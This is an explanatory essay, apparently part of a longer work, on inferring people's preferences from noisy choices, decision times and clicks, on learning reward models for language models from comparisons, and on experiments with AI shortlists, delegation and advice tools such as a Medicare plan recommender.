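If errors do follow one of the usual models (the logit rule, probit or the drift-diffusion model), this cautious test still finds the preferred option, given enough data. It requires that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options. Random delays, such as those from a slow connection, don't undermine the result unless they systematically reverse this relationship. Impulses are more of a problem, because someone can grab a snack quickly without liking it much.

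Decision times can also help predict choices between options that a person has never compared. Suppose she chooses Hershey's over M&M's in one decision and Mars over M&M's in another, but chooses Mars faster. She probably likes Mars more than Hershey's, so she would probably choose it over Hershey's. In an interview with EU Research, Alós-Ferrer says that about 80% of such predictions were correct in data from a snack experiment, compared with 50% for random guessing.

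This method requires errors to be symmetric, meaning that an error of any given size is equally likely to favour either option. It also requires a specific measure of speed rather than the average time. If she picks Mars over M&M's with probability p, the measure is the time within which she makes the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of Mars. If p is 80%, that is the time within which she makes the fastest quarter of them.

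An assistant can use the drift-diffusion model to measure how much better one option is. It scores each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average score by the average decision time. The table uses the same settings as the earlier example of that model, with a noise scale of 1 and an average decision time of one second for two equal options.

| Utility advantage of A | Picks A | Average time | Average score divided by average time |
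|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 s | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 s | 2.0 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 s | 4.0 |

She picks A almost every time whether its advantage is 4 or 8, so her choices alone hardly distinguish the two. But the ratio in the last column doubles whenever the advantage doubles. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses this ratio to build a general method for estimating preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that decision times are essentially free to collect and don't interrupt the user.

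### Doubt, repetition and rewording

An assistant can also ask a person how sure she is. Suppose Alice chooses A twice, each time giving a 40% chance that she is wrong, and then chooses B, giving a 10% chance. If her stated doubt (cognitive uncertainty) is accurate and her errors are independent, the odds that A is better are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 1 to 4, so her one confident choice outweighs the two doubtful ones. But weighting her choices this way misleads the assistant if she is confidently wrong about the traffic.

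Repeating the same question shows how noisy someone's choices are but doesn't reveal an error she makes every time. To find that kind of error, the assistant has to ask the question in another way. It could ask Alice to choose between the two roads by name, then between two unnamed routes with the same journey times and tolls. If she picks the ring road by name and the motorway by its figures, she may have been wrong about the traffic, or she may like something about the ring road that the figures leave out, such as the view. The assistant can then ask a more specific question to find out which.

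People's explanations of their choices are not always reliable either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments by Petter Johansson and co-authors in which people chose between pictures of faces and the researchers secretly swapped some of the choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. If an app misrecorded Alice's choice and asked her to explain it, she might give a convincing reason for a route she hadn't chosen.

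### When clicks measure impulse

Websites and apps learn about users mostly from clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party where a guest finishes a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, thinking the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user views a stream of items such as posts or videos. Her reflective side decides whether to visit the site, and gets value from the items until it has had enough. Her impulsive side wants one more item whenever the last one was tempting, and she can't leave while it is in control. Let v be the value of an item while she is still interested, W the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q the chance after each item that she is still interested, and p the chance that an item tempts her to view another.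 If she visits,

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps her there. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 80%, so she is interested in five items on average. The table shows what happens as the site makes its items more tempting but no better.

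| Chance that an item tempts her | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the items become more tempting, the user's viewing rises steadily while her benefit falls, until she suddenly stops visiting. Kleinberg and co-authors prove that when a site can vary only how tempting its items are, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, she would also view ten items if nothing tempted her and the site held her interest for longer, with a q of 90%. Her net benefit would then be 10, but the site couldn't distinguish the two cases by the length of her sessions.

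The site in this model is designed only to make its users happy, but it still harms them because it treats viewing time as a measure of what they want. Temptation isn't always bad, since tempting items can also be more enjoyable. If the value of an item in the example rose steadily from 2 to 2.8 as the chance of temptation went from 0% to 100%, the user's net benefit would peak at 6 when the chance was 50% and then fall, even as she viewed more.

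Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't make it. The assumption suggests that an assistant should treat a user's decision to come back tomorrow as better evidence of value than a long session tonight, because in the model only the reflective side decides whether to visit.

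### Training AI systems on comparisons

Developers of language models use the same kind of inference on a large scale. People see two answers to a question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They usually assume that people choose by the logit rule, with the scores as utilities and a noise scale of 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

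Learning from people's choices works well even when they make many errors, as long as the errors are of the kind the learning method assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 simulated comparisons, in which noise changed 33.6% of the choices. The training results still followed the mathematical trend that the paper predicts, though slightly less closely.

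*Human irrationality* (2021) tested how well a program could infer what simulated people with various biases wanted. Assuming the wrong form of bias harmed the inferences far more than the bias itself did. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes logit errors infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

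The harm from a wrong model of a person depends on how the model is wrong. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small, deliberately designed bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better models of human mistakes improve the result.

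People's comparisons can also form a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which people prefer answer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time and C to B 64% of the time. The fitted scores are then higher on average for one type of answer, even though the paper's measure of people's actual comparisons favours the other type. Such circles can arise when different features of the answers matter in different comparisons.

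Another problem is that the comparisons come from many people with different tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that researchers can't identify the types of people who made a set of comparisons between two answers, and that they need rankings of three or more answers to do so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling the comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends partly on whom the developers asked and which model they fitted.

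Researchers have tried several ways to learn from choices that contain mistakes. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) uses a method that doesn't fix in advance how differences in score translate into choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed noise from one response to the next, whereas earlier methods gave less weight to every response in a situation prone to bias, including those of people who had avoided the bias. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds decision times and proves that, under the drift-diffusion model, they let a system adapt to new people whose preferences it couldn't have inferred from comparisons alone.

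### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person already knows what she likes, even if she sometimes chooses wrongly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is an early paper that drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly picks from several options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person requests an option in each round, a robot decides which one she gets, and she sees how good it was, while the robot sees only her requests.

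If she knows what she likes and asks for her best option most often, the robot can simply give her whatever she has requested most. On average, it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the two of them continue. But this strategy can fail if she is still learning what she likes.

Suppose Alice has just moved to the area. She knows that the ring road is clear on 60% of mornings. The motorway is clear on 80%, but she doesn't know that. She tries it once, gets stuck in traffic, and asks for the ring road on the next nine mornings. Her record looks like that of a driver who prefers the ring road and picks the motorway by mistake one time in ten. If an app concludes this and always sends her by the ring road, she will never discover her mistake. Chan and co-authors prove that this combination of person and robot can settle permanently on the worse option.

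They also prove that a robot can avoid this if she asks most often for the option that has worked best so far. The robot has to retry every option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise give her the one she requests most. In the long run, she then gets her best option almost every time.

Someone who chooses badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose Alice takes the same road again after a clear morning and the other road after a bad one. On her own she would keep switching indefinitely, taking the motorway on two-thirds of mornings. But the app can infer from each request exactly how the last trip went. Chan and co-authors prove that an assistant which knows she behaves this way can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every result directly. An assistant that treated her switching as noise would lose most of this information.

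The robot in this model can override the person's request, but an assistant that leaves the choice to her can only suggest that she try the motorway again. If she refuses, the assistant has to work out why.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that proposes one change at a time, such as an edit to a program or a draft. The person accepts the change or keeps what she has. She may refuse because the change is bad, but also because it is too hard to judge. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite that would improve her code because checking it would take all day. In the model, the chance that she accepts is

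P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty))),

where the gain is how much the change improves things by her standards, and the difficulty grows with the size of the change. The parameter ρ measures how much difficulty puts her off, and κ how consistently she responds.

An assistant can't tell from a single refusal which of the two reasons applies, but a smaller proposal can help. Suppose the programmer refuses a large rewrite, and the assistant considers it equally likely that she dislikes the new design or that she couldn't check it. It then proposes the same design for one file. Suppose she would accept this 10% of the time if she dislikes the design and 80% of the time if checking was the problem. If she accepts, the probability that checking was the problem rises from 50% to 89%. If she refuses again, it falls to 18% instead.

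To learn how strongly difficulty deters someone (ρ), the assistant needs to propose changes of the right size. The next table uses an example from the paper in which the gain equals the size of the change, the difficulty is the size squared, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The last column gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about a parameter.

| Size of change | Chance that she accepts | Information about ρ |
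|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

Her answer reveals little about ρ when the change is small, because a small change is easy to check and so her answer hardly depends on ρ. It also reveals little when the change is very large, because she will almost certainly refuse. Her answer is hardest to predict at a size of 2, but the effect of ρ is still growing there, so the most informative size is larger, at about 3. Zhu and co-authors prove that if difficulty eventually outgrows the gain as changes get bigger, the most informative proposal about ρ is always one she is more likely to refuse than accept.

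They tested an assistant that takes this into account by planning two proposals ahead, including what it would learn from each answer. In one simulation, the user had one of four goals, the assistant didn't know which, and it could make five proposals. When large changes were hard to judge, the user reached her goal in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for a similar assistant that looked only one proposal ahead. An assistant that knew her preferences and limits from the start succeeded 99% of the time. When changes were easier to judge, planning further ahead brought no benefit.

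In a second simulation, the assistant could make only two proposals. It could propose one of two final goals right away, or first suggest an intermediate step to find out which goal the user preferred. An assistant that looked two proposals ahead and planned for what it would learn from the first answer always suggested the step first, and it succeeded 81.5% of the time. An assistant that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn never suggested the step first, and it succeeded 55.5% of the time.

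The simulated users behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed, so these results don't show how well it would work with people. The model also measures only the user's final outcome. In the model, a refused proposal only uses up one of the assistant's turns, but a real programmer who has to reject several rewrites that are too large to check may stop reading the suggestions. An assistant could avoid some of those refusals by asking the programmer how large a change she is willing to check.

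## Does this kind of help improve real people's choices?

Shortlists are easiest to test on tasks with a right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph, because the experimenter can count mistakes. When people choose a health plan, the experimenter can see which plan they picked and estimate its cost, but has no correct answer for how much cost should matter to them.

### Lists that grow when the computer is unsure

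Several of these experiments use conformal prediction. A computer program scores the possible labels for photographs whose contents are known, and a designer picks a cut-off that, say, 95% of the correct labels pass. For each new photograph, the program lists every label that passes the cut-off. If the new photographs resemble the old ones, the list will contain the correct label about 95% of the time. The list will be short when the program's confidence is high and longer when it is low.

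Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists on 450 paid participants and published their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned each person one of three tasks and either no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list, with 50 people in each of the nine groups. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed how the model had ranked the answers. Participants could also pick an answer not on the list.

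The last two columns show how much each kind of list improved accuracy compared with no help, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.8 puts the average person with a list ahead of about 79% of people without one.

| Task | Model alone | Average length of conformal list | Gain from three fixed answers | Gain from conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
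| Identify the emotion in an online comment | 67.2% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Say what kind of thing a name refers to | 91.1% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The conformal lists helped more than the fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. They did not reliably save time.

On the object task, people were more accurate than the model even without help, and the conformal lists improved their accuracy further. On the other two tasks, the model alone did better than people with its help. For example, people identified 59.1% of the emotions correctly with a conformal list, while the model's first choice was correct 67.2% of the time. People also tended to do worse with a list than without one on bandages and batteries, which the model was bad at recognising.

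### When people have to choose from the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people do better if they can't overrule the list. In the experiment, 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a cat or a truck. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. In the strict version, participants had to choose from a conformal list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any of the remaining labels.

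The strict version, which limited people to the answers on the list, produced more correct answers than the lenient version across the whole range of settings that performed well. In the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when it wasn't on the list, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the strict version would have allowed them too.

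As random utility models predict, people also did better with shorter lists when the list contained the right answer, except on the easiest photographs. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used the same idea to find the best cut-off. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a list of five would also have picked it from any shorter list that included it, so one answer provides evidence about many cut-offs.

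A person who must choose from a list will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer, even if she would have found that answer alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, estimated how often such lists cause errors that people would have avoided alone. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some of these errors, and the most accurate systems caused them in more than 1% of cases.

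Suppose people label 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly on their own and 880 with a strict list. The list might have corrected 145 mistakes and caused 25 new ones. The net gain is large, but if the photographs were medical scans, doctors using the list would misdiagnose 25 patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Straitouri and colleagues treat all mistakes as equally harmful, so a designer who considers some mistakes worse than others would have to weight them differently.

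Most participants in these experiments had no expertise relevant to the task. Straitouri and colleagues cite an exception, a study of a Google tool that suggests several possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

### Fighting a fire with a better player

In the shortlist model described earlier, an assistant that is clearly more accurate than the person should choose alone. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, found an exception. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to extinguish. An AI player trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the person could choose only among tiles with scores close to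 the highest.

At the best setting for how close the scores had to be, people's results were 29.65% better than when they played alone, which means roughly 30% fewer tiles caught fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI, even though the AI played much better than unassisted people. The 2.31% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best, but people beat the AI at several settings.

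In the earlier model, the shortlist had a fixed length. Here the length varied, so the person had little or no choice when the AI rated one move clearly best and more choice when it did not. To see why this matters, suppose the classifier is confident about 700 of 1,000 photographs and unsure about the other 300.

| Who chooses | Correct when confident (of 700) | Correct when unsure (of 300) | Total correct |
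|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 679 | 171 | 850 |
| Person, from a shortlist every time | 610 | 207 | 817 |
| Person, only when the classifier is unsure | 679 | 207 | 886 |

A person who makes every choice introduces more errors in easy cases than she corrects in hard ones. She can't introduce those errors when a confident classifier shows her only one option. A strict list that sometimes contains a single option is therefore partly a shortlist and partly an assistant that makes the choice itself.

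Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and accept that the result may not carry over to real decisions. They also did not test a version in which players could overrule the AI.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Results across many kinds of AI help are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which made up about 85% of the results. In tasks such as writing or drawing, people with AI did better than the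 better of the two alone by 0.19, though that could be chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This fits the prediction that a person who makes the final choice should be at least about as accurate as the assistant. Two tasks from one of the studies, which had the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast.

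| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not reliably change the results.

The average depends on which studies it includes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one more inflated by chance.

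Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers mainly generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier set. It finds that people do better with AI than without it, but that a person and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

Many experiments may give people too little chance to learn how to use the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Most gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback, but the paper calls this result tentative.

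### Which cases to hand over, and what to show

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked which decisions an AI should make alone and what it should tell people about the rest. Their online participants judged whether statements were true or false. An AI gave each statement a probability x of being true, and the researchers had checked that these probabilities were reliable on average.

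An AI that simply follows its own estimate will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be how often people are right after seeing that estimate. Accuracy is then highest if the AI decides alone whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

For instance, if the AI is 95% sure that a statement is true but people who see this figure are right only 90% of the time, the AI should decide. In the experiment, people did worse than the AI alone when it was confident, because they gave its estimate too little weight, but better when it was unsure.

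The shape of V also determines how much to disclose. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when the AI reports 50%, 76% when it reports 70%, and 88% when it reports 90%. If the AI reports 50% for half the cases and 90% for the other half, people are right 79% of the time. If it instead reports the average, 70%, for every case, people are right 76% of the time. The curve that Agarwal and colleagues estimated bends the same way, so full disclosure is best.

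They then tested five designs in a second experiment, and each design's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. The best design let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other cases along with its estimate. But people did about as well on those cases without the estimate. When people had to make every decision, seeing the estimate helped a lot, and a three-level signal ("likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true") worked about as well as an exact probability.

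### Advice on drug plans

In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) studied older Californians choosing among 22 Medicare drug plans in late 2016. They invited 29,451 patients of a large medical group to take part, and 1,185 enrolled. Some of the people they invited were not eligible, so the 4% enrollment rate understates interest in the offer.

The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first got links to public resources. The second got an online tool that imported their prescriptions and listed every plan with its estimated total cost to them and an official quality rating. The third got the same tool with the plans in the same order, but this version also scored each plan out of 100 and labelled the top three "recommended for you".

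In the first group, 28% switched plans. Information alone raised this by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while information with a recommendation raised it by 8 points. Since about 80% of the people who enrolled used the website, the effect on those who did was probably closer to 10 points. The recommendation also raised the share who were very satisfied with the process of choosing from 39% to 47%, but it also raised the share who spent more than an hour choosing from 75% to 83%.

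Switching helps only if the new plan is better. *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that costs fell significantly more when the tool gave recommendations. It estimates that the tool could save Medicare patients up to $680 million if everyone had access to it. That is about $16 for each of the 43 million people in the drug programme, far less than the savings Abaluck and Gruber thought people were missing.

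The people who signed up were younger, richer and more used to computers than those who did not. Among those who signed up, the people who went on to use the tool were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to switch plans even without it. Bundorf and colleagues also predicted how strongly each invited person would respond to the advice, and those with the largest predicted response were the least likely to sign up. This suggests that a tool people have to seek out will miss many of those who choose badly. It doesn't prove that the people with the largest predicted response had the most to gain, since someone can also respond strongly to advice because she is easily led. The 2024 published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?*, also examines who uses such tools.

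### Four objections

People in the experiments accepted an assistant's suggestions uncritically less often than critics might expect. When Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the lists contained the right answer, participants picked from the conformal lists about that often, but relied slightly too much on the fixed lists. Agarwal and colleagues found instead that people trusted the AI too little, because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. The better remedy is to measure, case by case, whether people improve on the assistant's answer or make it worse, since telling everyone to be more sceptical can't fix both too much trust and too little.

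People who always get help may also lose the skill to choose without it, or never acquire it. The fact-checking experiment provides some support for this. People put in less effort when the AI gave them a confident estimate, although this reduced the quality of their own judgment only slightly. But an experiment lasting less than an hour can't show what happens over years. To find out, researchers would have to give people an assistant for months, take it away, and compare them with people who never had one. Until then, a cautious designer could occasionally let users choose first and then show them how their choice compares. This feedback might also help them learn when to trust the assistant.

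Loss of practice matters more for some choices than others. A doctor needs to be able to diagnose patients when the computer fails, but most people don't need to stay in practice at comparing drug plans, because they could go back to asking a friend or an adviser if the assistant disappeared.

A seller who controls the list can use it to steer people. The Medicare trial suggests how much a label might influence them, because both versions of the tool showed the plans in the same order and differed only in the scores and recommendations. Switching was 7 points higher with the recommendations, though the evidence for that difference is only moderate. The researchers had no commission to earn, but a company that did could put the same label on the plan that paid it most.

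Strict lists are especially risky when a seller draws them up, because the buyer can't look for missing options. Letting people see all the options would address this, but the photograph experiment suggests that it makes choices less accurate when the list is honest. Alternatively, the list could stay strict, but someone other than the seller could draw it up, and an auditor could check which options it leaves out and for whom.

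Paternalism is a problem even if nobody profits from it. The score in the Medicare tool combined cost and the official quality rating by a fixed formula, as if everyone should trade one for the other at the same rate. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that the recommendations changed people's choices both by telling them about the plans and by influencing what they valued in a plan. The second effect could correct a mistake, such as paying for coverage someone would never use, but it could also replace a person's reasonable preference with the designer's.

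An assistant that learned the weights from other customers' choices would avoid imposing an expert's view, but it would copy those customers' mistakes. At the company Bhargava and colleagues studied, most employees chose a dominated plan, so an assistant that recommended what similar people had chosen would often recommend a dominated plan too. It seems better for the assistant to remove dominated plans for everyone and ask each person about the remaining trade-offs, for example how much more they would pay each month to avoid a large bill in January.

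### Shortlist, default or purchase

Consumer agents, meaning AI programs that act for a shopper, can now buy things as well as suggest them. An agent could show its user a shortlist, propose one option that it will buy unless she objects, or simply buy it. Which is best depends on how much more accurate her involvement would make the choice, what a mistake would cost, and how much she values her time. Buying outright is better than a shortlist when

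(improvement in accuracy from her choosing) × (cost of a mistake) < (cost of her time).

Here are two invented examples.

| | Printer ink | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong purchase | £5 | £200 |
| Agent is right if it buys outright | 97% | 90% |
| She is right if she picks from its shortlist | 99% | 97% |
| Cost of the time she spends choosing | £0.50 | £2 |
| Average total cost if the agent buys | £0.15 | £20 |
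| Average total cost with a shortlist | £0.55 | £8 |

The agent should buy the ink and ask about the flight. It also has to estimate its own accuracy correctly. Agarwal and colleagues could check their AI's estimates against a database of true and false statements. A shopping agent can check its estimates only against returns, complaints and later purchases, and someone who dislikes her flight time may never mention it.

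A recommended default takes little of the user's time, and it reaches people who would never open a comparison tool. But it protects users only if they look at it. Inertia in health insurance suggests that many won't, and for them, setting a default is the same as making the purchase on their behalf. Defaults therefore make most sense for choices that are easy to reverse, or where the agent has good reason to think most people would agree with the default.

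Users also have to decide which purchases to hand over, and they may be bad at it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two imaginary crops would need. Participants had a simple rule for the easy crop but had to learn the hard one from experience, and they could hand either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people became less willing to let it handle the easy one, even though it still made the best possible predictions there. When it made errors on the easy crop, they sometimes became more willing to let it handle the hard one.

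Similarly, someone whose agent books a bad restaurant might stop letting it reorder ink, even though it does that well. An agent could reduce this problem by showing its record separately for each kind of purchase.

### How the shortlist models have fared

The trials support some of the predictions in earlier sections, but mostly for tasks with a right answer.

| Prediction | Evidence from people |
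|---|---|
| A shortlist can make the pair better than either partner alone | Yes, in the object task and the wildfire game |
| The pair does worse than a much more accurate assistant | Yes on average, but lists of varying length can avoid this |
| A shorter list helps if the best option is on it | Yes, for all but the easiest photographs |
| Letting people leave the list removes the gain | Partly, since they did worse than with strict lists but better than with no help |
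| Leaving out the option a person confuses with the best one helps | Only simulated people so far |
| Hiding the assistant's ranking prevents anchoring | These trials did not compare hidden and visible rankings |
| Varying the list can be fairer to people with different tastes | These trials did not test this |

In the earlier model, a shortlist gave no benefit once Alice had a button that showed all the routes. Cresswell and colleagues' participants were equally free to ignore the list, but they still did much better than people without one. They apparently treated the list as evidence about the right answer, which Alice never did. It is less clear how much weight they should give it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the theory behind these lists doesn't determine how a person should best use them.

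Simulations give some support to the idea that a list should leave out close rivals. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), a simulated expert labelled photographs more accurately with lists designed around the expert's typical mistakes than with conformal lists. The new lists were longer overall but paired the right answer with a close rival two to three times less often. The simulation modelled the expert's errors on real people's answers, so a trial with people would be a natural next step.

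To test these ideas on choices of taste, researchers need a measure of what suits a person other than the choice itself. With films, they could give people shortlists drawn up in different ways, assign some of them a film at random, and ask everyone how much they enjoyed what they watched. With pensions or health plans, the answer might take years, and people would never find out how they would have fared with the plan they turned down.
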